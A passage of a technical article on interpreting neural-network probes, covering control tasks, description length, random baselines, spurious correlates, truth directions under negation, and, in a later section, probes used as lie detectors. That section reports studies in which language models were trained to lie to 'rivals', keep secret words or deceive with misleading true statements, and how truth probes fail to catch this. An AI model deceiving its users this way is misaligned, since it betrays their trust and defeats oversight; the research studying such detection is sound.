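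Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identities, which the probe can decode more easily from that layer.

Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence. Each sentence usually occurs only once, so remembering its random label does not help on the test set. A control task has to assign its random labels to items that recur. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, gave random labels to pairs and triples of tokens when they probed for the frequencies of those sequences.

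*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in the activations from a given position in a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often at early positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control gave each position the same random label wherever it recurred. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, and probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled ones by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. A study of true and false statements about cities could similarly give each city a random label.

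Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question selectivity as a measure of a good probe. They ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also note that a control task removes all ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so a lookup table is the best possible solution.

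*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its method, which trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Activations that make words easy to recognise also make random tags easier to learn, so selectivity partly measures the network.

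### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for probe sizes that gave high selectivity. Voita and Titov avoided this search by replacing accuracy with description length, which measures both how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort the prediction takes.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because if it gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. A yes-or-no label takes 1 bit without a probe, about 0.15 bits if the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it gave it 0.1. Bob needs the probe as well, so the total has to include the bits needed to send it.

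One way to do this, the variational code, charges directly for the probe's weights, and charges less for weights that need not be precise. The online code is easier to run. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to send the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in growing blocks until Bob has all the labels. The total is

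*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of classes, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. If a concept is easy to extract, the probe is good after a few examples and the later blocks are cheap.

On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a large nonlinear probe got 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the random tags are better represented. With the online code, the description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first layer, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits, compared with roughly 5,100 for sending the tags without a probe. Voita and Titov repeated the word-vector comparison with ten probe designs. The random tags had higher accuracy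 in eight of them, but never a shorter description length.

Description length also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. For phrase types, the probe reached 86.4% accuracy on the trained network and 77.6% on the random one, while the online codes took 570 and 1,081 kilobits respectively. But description length still depends on the type of probe and the dataset, and like accuracy, it means little by itself.

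### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect control task. They take the aim of probing to be measuring how much information the activations *R* contain about a label *T*. The standard measure is mutual information:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average log loss on unlimited test data cannot be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), so subtracting that loss from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, so this view gives no reason to prefer simple probes.

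The argument then becomes an objection to probing itself. As in Alain and Bengio's image networks, the activations cannot contain information about the label that the input lacks. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations, so the two contain exactly the same information about the label. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score on any such network, and that score would depend on the language rather than the network.

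The assumption that no two sentences produce the same activations looks sound. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defends it for transformers and mentions a proof that it almost surely holds even when their weights are random. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions for such a result, so the only difficulty in recovering the text is computational.

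The usual reply is that probing measures how easily a concept can be extracted, not how much information the activations contain. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reply and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. Voita and Titov's description length is one definition. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses another. It measures how much information a stated family of probes can extract from the activations together with a baseline, such as the word's identity, and subtracts what the same family can extract from the baseline alone. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow from one layer to the next.

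If the reply is right, a probe should be able to distinguish two networks that preserve the same information. Comparing a trained network with a random one tests this. Voita and Titov's code for phrase types was nearly twice as long for the random network.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments also support the reply, somewhat against their intention. They compared multilingual BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information about parts of speech than the word alone does. Yet the estimates were lower for BERT than for fastText in six of eleven languages, by up to 4.2% in Turkish, even though each estimate used the best of 50 deep probes. The researchers attributed this to limited training data. So even powerful probes trained on real datasets measure what can be learned from a given number of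 examples rather than the information itself.

The weakness of this reply is that how easily a concept can be extracted depends on what is extracting it. What is easy for a logistic regression trained on 950,000 labelled words may not be easy for the network's next layer, and vice versa. Belinkov cites one study in which models' predictions tended to follow properties with short description lengths, and another that found a mismatch between what probes read well and what mattered when the model was trained further. Even so, scores from the same kind of probe and the same amount of data are enough to compare networks and layers.

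### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with a BERT whose weights are all random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the main directions of variation in its layers correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. These correlations would no longer be significant after a correction for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this may well be more than luck. The average of many random word vectors still preserves some information about which words occurred, and "awful" is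 more common in negative reviews. If so, sentiment can be decoded from the random network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had computed it.

The paper's proposal is to treat any finding about a network's internals as a statistical estimate and to test it against explicit alternatives. For a probe, the simplest test repeats the whole analysis on *B* copies of the network with random weights:

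*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the 5% level. Applied to three familiar results, with 100 random copies each, the test gave mixed answers:

- For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
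- For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- For the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe on the word vectors alone already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers on top reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved on it slightly and by the end were clearly better than the random ones.

The sentiment result suggests that a large margin over guessing is not, by itself, good evidence that the network learned something. It does not show that BERT has no representation of sentiment, because it comes from 1,000 sentences and averaged activations, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

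The right baseline depends on what is being tested. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the word vectors and randomising only the layers tests whether the trained layers added anything. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This is useful for testing claims about single neurons, but not for an ordinary linear probe, whose weights can rotate with the activations.

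Several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and random copies do not solve it. The nearly perpendicular directions for "rock" that Ramaswamy and colleagues found are a mild example. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or at least how much the result varies with the seed and the dataset. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses.

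Some of this uncertainty is easy to estimate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses the bootstrap on a test set of 2,474 prompts. The procedure randomly draws a new set of the same size from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After 1,000 rounds, it discards the 25 lowest and 25 highest scores and reports the range of the rest. This range accounts for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the choice of training data.

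### Many layers, many chances

Probing every layer and reporting the best score can produce a false positive, as uncorrected multiple comparisons did in the dead salmon fMRI study. On 200 balanced test examples, a useless probe scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of 32 such probes, one per layer, would score about 57% on average if their errors were independent.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. If none of them had detected anything, about 24 would still have passed a test at the 5% level by chance. The researchers correctly used one benchmark to choose the best layer for each dataset before validating the six winners separately.

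The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 80 layers, it reduces 0.05 to 0.000625, which would require 1,599 random networks by the formula above. The correction is also stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers share much of the residual stream. A solution that needs less compute is to run the whole sweep on each random network and compare the trained network's best layer with each random network's best layer. This is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough.

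### What a low score shows

A low score shows that this kind of probe, with these labels and this much data, could not read the concept at this place in the network. Researchers have often concluded that the concept is absent from the activations, which is almost never true if Pimentel and colleagues are right that the activations contain whatever information the input does. The labels may be the problem, as "black" and "white" were for the Othello network. The network may also store the concept in a nonlinear form or at another token, or represent it only weakly and still use it.

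A high score that barely beats a strong baseline can just as easily be misread as a sign that the trained network learned almost nothing about the concept. Probes for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the two probes reached similar scores in different ways, with the one on the untrained network relying more on recognising words.

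A low score is more informative when the same procedure succeeds elsewhere, for example on another concept at the same layer. An estimate of the best achievable score, which Belinkov calls a skyline, also helps. It could come from human annotators or from a model trained directly on the input. If that model also scores low, the labels may be the problem.

### A checklist

- Report the majority-class accuracy next to the probe's, or use AUC.
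- Train a classifier of similar power on the raw input.
- Train the probe on at least 20 copies of the network with random weights, and state which weights were random.
- Find something that recurs in the data, build a control task on it, and report selectivity or description length.
- Choose the layer on separate validation data, and include the whole sweep in any significance test.
- Give an interval for the probe's lead over its strongest baseline.
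- Before reporting that a concept is missing, try a nonlinear probe, other tokens and more data, and show that the procedure can find a concept that is there.

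## Checking that the probe found the concept and not a correlate

A probe can pass all these controls and still track something that often appears with the concept. Suppose researchers train a probe for "car" on photographs in which most cars are on roads. If the network recognises roads, a probe that detects roads will do well on new photographs of the same kind. It will also beat a classifier trained on the pixels and a probe on a random network, because neither recognises roads as well as the trained network.

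A probe that detects only a correlate scores better the more often the correlate and the concept go together. If cars and roads are both present or both absent in 95% of the test photographs, a car probe that detects only roads is right on those photographs and wrong on the other 5%. A probe that detects cars, with an ordinary error rate of 5%, gets the same score. To tell the two probes apart, we need to test them on photographs with a car and no road, or a road and no car.

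### Spurious cues in image probes

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, using only pictures that did not contain the object. For each object, they first trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. They then ran this probe on more pictures without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them, and trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from the ordinary negatives. On test pictures, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-alarm probes 74%. The directions of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

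The researchers conclude that much of ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it. The cosine probably overstates this effect, because they chose false alarms that scored high on the first probe. A probe trained on those false alarms would tend to point the same way whatever the first probe measured.

In their second, more direct test, they cut the objects out of the test pictures and put them on random backgrounds, so that a probe could no longer use the road to find the car. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this loss may come from the network rather than the probes, since its training data contained little that looks like a horse on a random background. Training a probe on such pictures would show how much the network still recognises. Probes trained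 to match the outline of the object lost less accuracy (from 63.3% to 59.0%), but they were poor to begin with, and no method got above 60.7% on the new backgrounds.

Researchers can also see which parts of a picture a probe relies on. At the probed layer, the activations form a grid over the picture, so a linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from the grid squares. For the ordinary probes, only 16% of the positive contributions came from the object itself. Probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

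For a third measure, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mirrored the pictures, turned them grey, added noise or changed the background, and measured how much of the resulting change in activations lay along the probe's direction. Ordinary probes scored between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means no change along that direction. These scores are harder to interpret than those from the other two measures, because a random direction would also score close to 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change.

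### Entangled and inconsistent concept vectors

When a network is trained on photographs, nobody knows exactly which properties it has learned to associate. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, avoided this problem by generating pictures of simple shapes with chosen colours and textures. They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shape was. They computed concept activation vectors for "red" and "triangle" in each network. The two vectors showed no positive similarity in the first network and a little in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept's vector.

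The vectors for colours that exclude each other had negative cosine similarity, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". The researchers call such vectors entangled.

Entanglement can make a network seem to use a concept that it doesn't use. One of the classes was "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. Using the method of Kim and colleagues, Nicolson and colleagues calculated how often a small step along each concept vector would raise the network's score for this class. In the second network, "red" came out as important, along with "striped" and "triangle", because the step towards "red" was partly a step towards "triangle". The network probably did not rely on red, since it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly.

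Vectors for one concept can also differ in meaning from layer to layer. Let *f* be the computation that turns the activations *a* of an earlier layer into those of a later one. Two vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent if, for every input,

*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

This holds when *f* only takes weighted sums, but generally fails when *f* includes ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single *v*₂ matches both changes.

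Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for "striped" from different layers of ResNet-50 were inconsistent, though less so than random vectors. The probes were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. Moving activations towards "striped" at a late layer raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", but at earlier layers the network seemed insensitive to stripes. The researchers suspect that different layers represent different components of the concept. They recommend computing vectors at several layers and checking the cosine similarities between vectors for related concepts.

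### Looking for truth without labels

Truth has many correlates. True sentences tend to sound plausible, appear in the training text, and be what a helpful model says. Human labels add human belief as another correlate, because people label a sentence "true" when they think it is true.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It works as follows:

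1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising the average over all questions of

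[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time, so the second term adds a penalty unless one probability is close to zero. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five language models, the method was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy.

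They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This hardly affected most of them, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe can recover correct answers that a model does not give, though it came from one model.

### Other features with the same loss

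The method assumes that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Such a property *h* could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the others. If the probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

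The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in several experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, then trained many probes that differed only in their random starting values. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

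In a more realistic version, each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that the probes may instead detect only which word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice in the prompt. In another experiment, the prompt left out Alice's opinion on the final example but described her as always answering wrongly about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then matched Alice's wrong answers about companies, while staying accurate on other topics.

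Principal component analysis and clustering, two simpler methods that ignore consistency, also picked up the added word and Alice's stated opinion. Contrast-consistent search therefore seems to find whatever varies most between the two versions of a question once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the original method relies on the implicit assumption that the most prominent remaining feature is knowledge. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answers were still decodable.

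### Negated sentences

Training a probe with labels does not ensure that it finds the concept rather than a correlate. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested contrast-consistent search and an earlier truth probe trained with labels, and found that both fail to generalise "in very basic ways". The best-known failure is that probes trained on affirmative statements do not work on negated ones. The model they used was LLaMA 30b, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

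A correlate of truth that would produce this failure is whether the names in a sentence belong together:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the names belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is the capital of Italy. | no | no |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | no | yes |
| Paris is not the capital of Italy. | yes | no |

The two properties agree in the first two rows and disagree in the last two. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could learn either property. If it learned the second, it would get every negated sentence wrong.

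Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made transfer between datasets the main test. They trained probes on one set of simple true and false statements and tested them on sets about other subjects or with a different sentence structure. Successful transfer between subjects rules out correlates that belong to one subject, such as how famous a city is, but not correlates that all the sets share.

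Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure under negation by separating truth from the affirmative or negative form of a sentence. In simplified notation, their description of a statement's activations is

*h* ≈ *m* + *t* *g* + *t* *s* *k*

Here *m* is an average for the topic, *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is a truth direction that works for both forms, and *k* is a second direction whose meaning reverses under negation.

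If all the training statements are affirmative, *s* is always 1, and the difference of means points along *g* + *k*. Applied to a negated statement, this direction gives a score of

*t* (*g* − *k*) · (*g* + *k*) = *t* (|*g*|² − |*k*|²)

apart from a constant. The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly if *g* is longer than *k*, and in reverse if *k* is longer. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the training data, the *k* terms cancel and the difference of means points along *g*. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex, realistic lies.

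The formula also fits a later finding about layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements are nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes have an AUC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and they generalise well only in the middle layers. In the formula, *k* would dominate in the early layers and *g* in later ones. Someone who compared layers using only affirmative statements would see no reason to avoid layer 4.

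Researchers have since tested probes on other changes to the form of a statement. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also work on statements joined by "and" or "or", although on some topics they do noticeably worse with "or". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) tests contrast-consistent search in a similar way, using matched pairs of harmful and safe statements to check whether the probe's answers stay consistent when a statement is reversed.

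### When every label has its own format

In studies of reasoning, as with the newspapers and novels, the source of an example can give away its label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning, using 250 deductive problems from one benchmark, 250 inductive ones from a second and 250 abductive ones (choosing the best explanation) from a third. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it could have done so from vocabulary and layout, which differed between the benchmarks.

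The researchers then used regression to remove from the activations whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, and guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation, but accuracy would almost certainly have fallen this far even if the model represented kinds of reasoning perfectly. The benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same label in this data, so removing one removes the other. The study does show that the original 100% accuracy is no evidence for a representation of reasoning. Such evidence would require data in which each kind of reasoning appears in several formats and each format includes several kinds of reasoning.

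A probe can also learn a correlate of the concept when each label has its own models. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret, with four copies for each of five words. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from the activations, even when the conversation was about something unrelated. However, activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes may have identified the copy instead of the word, as the researchers acknowledge. Training the probes on some copies and testing them on others would help to separate these explanations.

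A probe can still work when the format changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) took truth probes trained on plain text with Marks and Tegmark's procedure and tested them on statements in chat format. The AUC was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, compared with about 0.98 for probes trained in the chat format.

### Probes for deception

Many researchers hope to use truth probes as lie detectors. Such a probe has to work on a model giving false answers, but its training examples usually come from a model giving true ones. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that this mismatch alone can invert the probe's readings.

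In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. When a user asks for it, the model should tell the truth if the user claims to be an ally and give the opposite bit if the user claims to be a rival. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired answers, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals in every test. Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the secret bit, using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC at the final layer was 0.006, averaged over three training runs.

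An AUC near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair in reverse, which it could not do without information about the true bit, so the score does not show that the model learned to hide the truth from the probe. In the training data, which comes from conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the data does not determine which of the two the probe reads. With rivals they are opposites, so the AUCs for the two add up to exactly 1, and the same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. The same reversal occurs with negated sentences, where the correlate is the names of cities rather than the answer.

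A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, reached an AUC of 1.000 on the rivals. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the added variety may not explain the whole improvement. No weighted sum of the required answer and the listener gives the true bit, so the probe cannot have combined separate readings of those two, and the bit must still be decodable in some other form. The prompt states the bit, which limits what the result shows, because the activations may simply retain a copy. In a version where the model had to work out the bit, none of the models tested lied reliably.

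Jayabahu also warns against training a new probe for each condition. Llama-3.1-8B received 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each variant had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, as if some instructions hid the truth and others did not. A single probe trained on a reference instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14. For one instruction, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986, although both were perfect on new conversations with allies.

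Other results on deception vary widely. In a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Jayabahu cites, probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions transferred to new cases of strategic deception with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the average AUC outside the training domain fell to 0.376 after further reinforcement learning, with large differences between the four models. Jayabahu does not claim that the ambiguity in the ally game explains this failure.

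*Did you lie?* (2026) compares several lie detectors on models told to lie and models trained to lie. Its researchers trained 13 reasoning models to lie and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Most existing models trained to lie did not meet this standard. When a prompt told a model to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. When the lying came from training, every detector based on activations or output probabilities became much worse. So truth probes, which now transfer fairly well across topics and simple rewordings, are still not reliable enough to certify that a model is honest.

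### Truth, plausibility, belief and output

Part of the difficulty is that "truth probe" can refer to at least four things, which agree on most simple sentences.

A sentence is true if it matches the facts. "Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to go round the Sun" is true, although many people would guess otherwise.

A false sentence can be plausible, meaning that it sounds true, like "Sydney is the capital of Australia." *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief, especially on falsehoods that people of an earlier era accepted. But it also found that the direction separating those falsehoods from ones that nobody in that era believed was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that the probe was not simply detecting what people of the time would have accepted.

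What a model represents as true depends on its training. For a model trained only on text from before 2020, this may include "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union". A probe that read the model's representation perfectly would get this sentence wrong if it were labelled by today's facts. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for finding out what a model knows, as distinct from what people know or think the model knows. A model may also represent a statement as neither true nor false, so *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses three classes. In its tests on 16 models, probes that read only the last token were less accurate and generalised less well. But these probes were originally designed for two classes, so the choice of token may not be the only reason.

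What a model says also depends on the situation. A model asked to play a flat-Earth believer may write "The Earth is flat" regardless of what it represents as true. A probe trained only on a model's honest answers can learn to detect the answer the model is about to give instead of what it represents as true, as in the ally game.

A statement can deceive without being false. Someone who has eaten nine of ten biscuits can mislead a friend by saying "I had a biscuit". Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A probe that only distinguishes true statements from false ones would miss this kind of deception, even if it were perfectly accurate.

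### Tests to ask for

Negation is the easiest test because it reverses a sentence's truth value while changing very few words. Researchers should train the probe on affirmative statements and report the AUC separately for negated ones. An AUC near 0.5 means the probe's direction carries almost no information about whether negated statements are true. An AUC near 0 means the direction tracks a property whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. Adding negated statements to the training data can correct the direction, but researchers then need to test it on a new form, such as statements with "or".

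To test a probe on new domains, researchers should hold out a whole topic, dataset or format. If the labels depend on which model produced the activations, they should hold out whole models too. When comparing prompts or training stages, they should keep one probe fixed and report its scores alongside those of any retrained probes.

The most informative test examples contain either the concept or a likely correlate, but not both. For a deception probe, these include honest mistakes, misleading truths and lines spoken by a fictional character. For the ambition probe of Abdelwahab and colleagues, "The archer aims at the target" uses a word associated with ambition but doesn't express it, while "One day this company will be mine" expresses ambition without such a word. The test set should cover all four combinations of concept and correlate, with accuracy reported separately for each. A probe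 that detects only the concept is accurate in all four, whereas one that detects only the correlate is wrong in the two where just one of them is present.

These two groups are usually rare in natural data, so researchers have to write or search for examples. An accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 examples in a group, and 2.5 with 400. Each test can rule out only a correlate that somebody has thought of. A good way to find other correlates is to look at the examples a probe gets wrong with high confidence, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did with their false alarms.

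## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A truth probe can work on negated sentences, new topics and new formats even if what it reads has no effect on the model's answers. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activations and measure how the output changes, or calculate the effect a small change would have.

### Why unused information stays in the activations

Layers only add to the residual stream, so information can remain there after the model has stopped using it. An early layer may represent the tense of a verb because the next layer uses it, and a probe can still read the tense twenty layers later, when no remaining layer does. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information. Training scores only the network's output, so it does little to remove such information.

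Later layers cannot use some of the information that a probe can read. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then combines them into the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the weights that combine them must have a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the space. Changing the hidden numbers along a direction in this null space does not change the layer's output, yet a probe could read a concept perfectly along that direction.

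### Concept sensitivity

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method of Kim and colleagues, calculates the effect of a change without making one. Let *s*(*h*) be the network's score for a class such as "zebra", as a function of the activations *h* at the probed layer, and let *v* be the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity for one picture is the slope of the class score along the vector:

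*S* = ∇*s*(*h*) · *v*

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this slope is positive:

TCAV score = (number of pictures with *S* > 0) / (number of pictures)

A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the model's zebra score for 90% of the zebra pictures.

Any vector gives a TCAV score, even one computed from a meaningless set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random pictures, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. With that many runs, even an average of 0.52 may be statistically significant, so the size of the score matters too.

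The score also doesn't measure how steep the slopes are. If a step towards "striped" raised the zebra score by a negligible amount in every picture, the TCAV score would be 1, but if it raised the zebra score sharply in 60% of the pictures and lowered it slightly in the rest, the TCAV score would be only 0.6. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that avoids this by averaging the slopes, and compares the result with the average for random pictures.

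Both versions depend on the vector pointing at the intended concept, and it may not. The "red" vector, for example, was partly a "triangle" vector. A slope also describes only the effect of a very small step, so a network can respond quite differently when the concept is removed entirely.

### Erasure

Erasure removes a concept from the activations and measures how much worse the network then does its task. For a probe with direction *w*, the simplest way is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along *w*:

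*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / |*w*|²) *w*

In the small example used earlier to compare probes, the covariance-corrected direction was (4,3) and the new point was (2,3). Its score is 17 and |*w*|² is 25, so the formula subtracts 0.68 × (4,3) and leaves (−0.72, 0.96), which has a score of 0. Every other point also ends up with a score of 0, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. Because the probe's threshold was 13, a score of 0 makes every input look strongly negative. Subtracting (*w* · *h* − 13) / |*w*|² times *w* instead would put every input on the threshold, where the probe favors neither class.

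Removing one direction rarely removes a concept completely, because a new probe can often find the concept along another. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what is left until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method on BERT. They erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, from the activations that BERT uses to predict words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so accuracy without erasure was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as each erasure had removed.

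| Property | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
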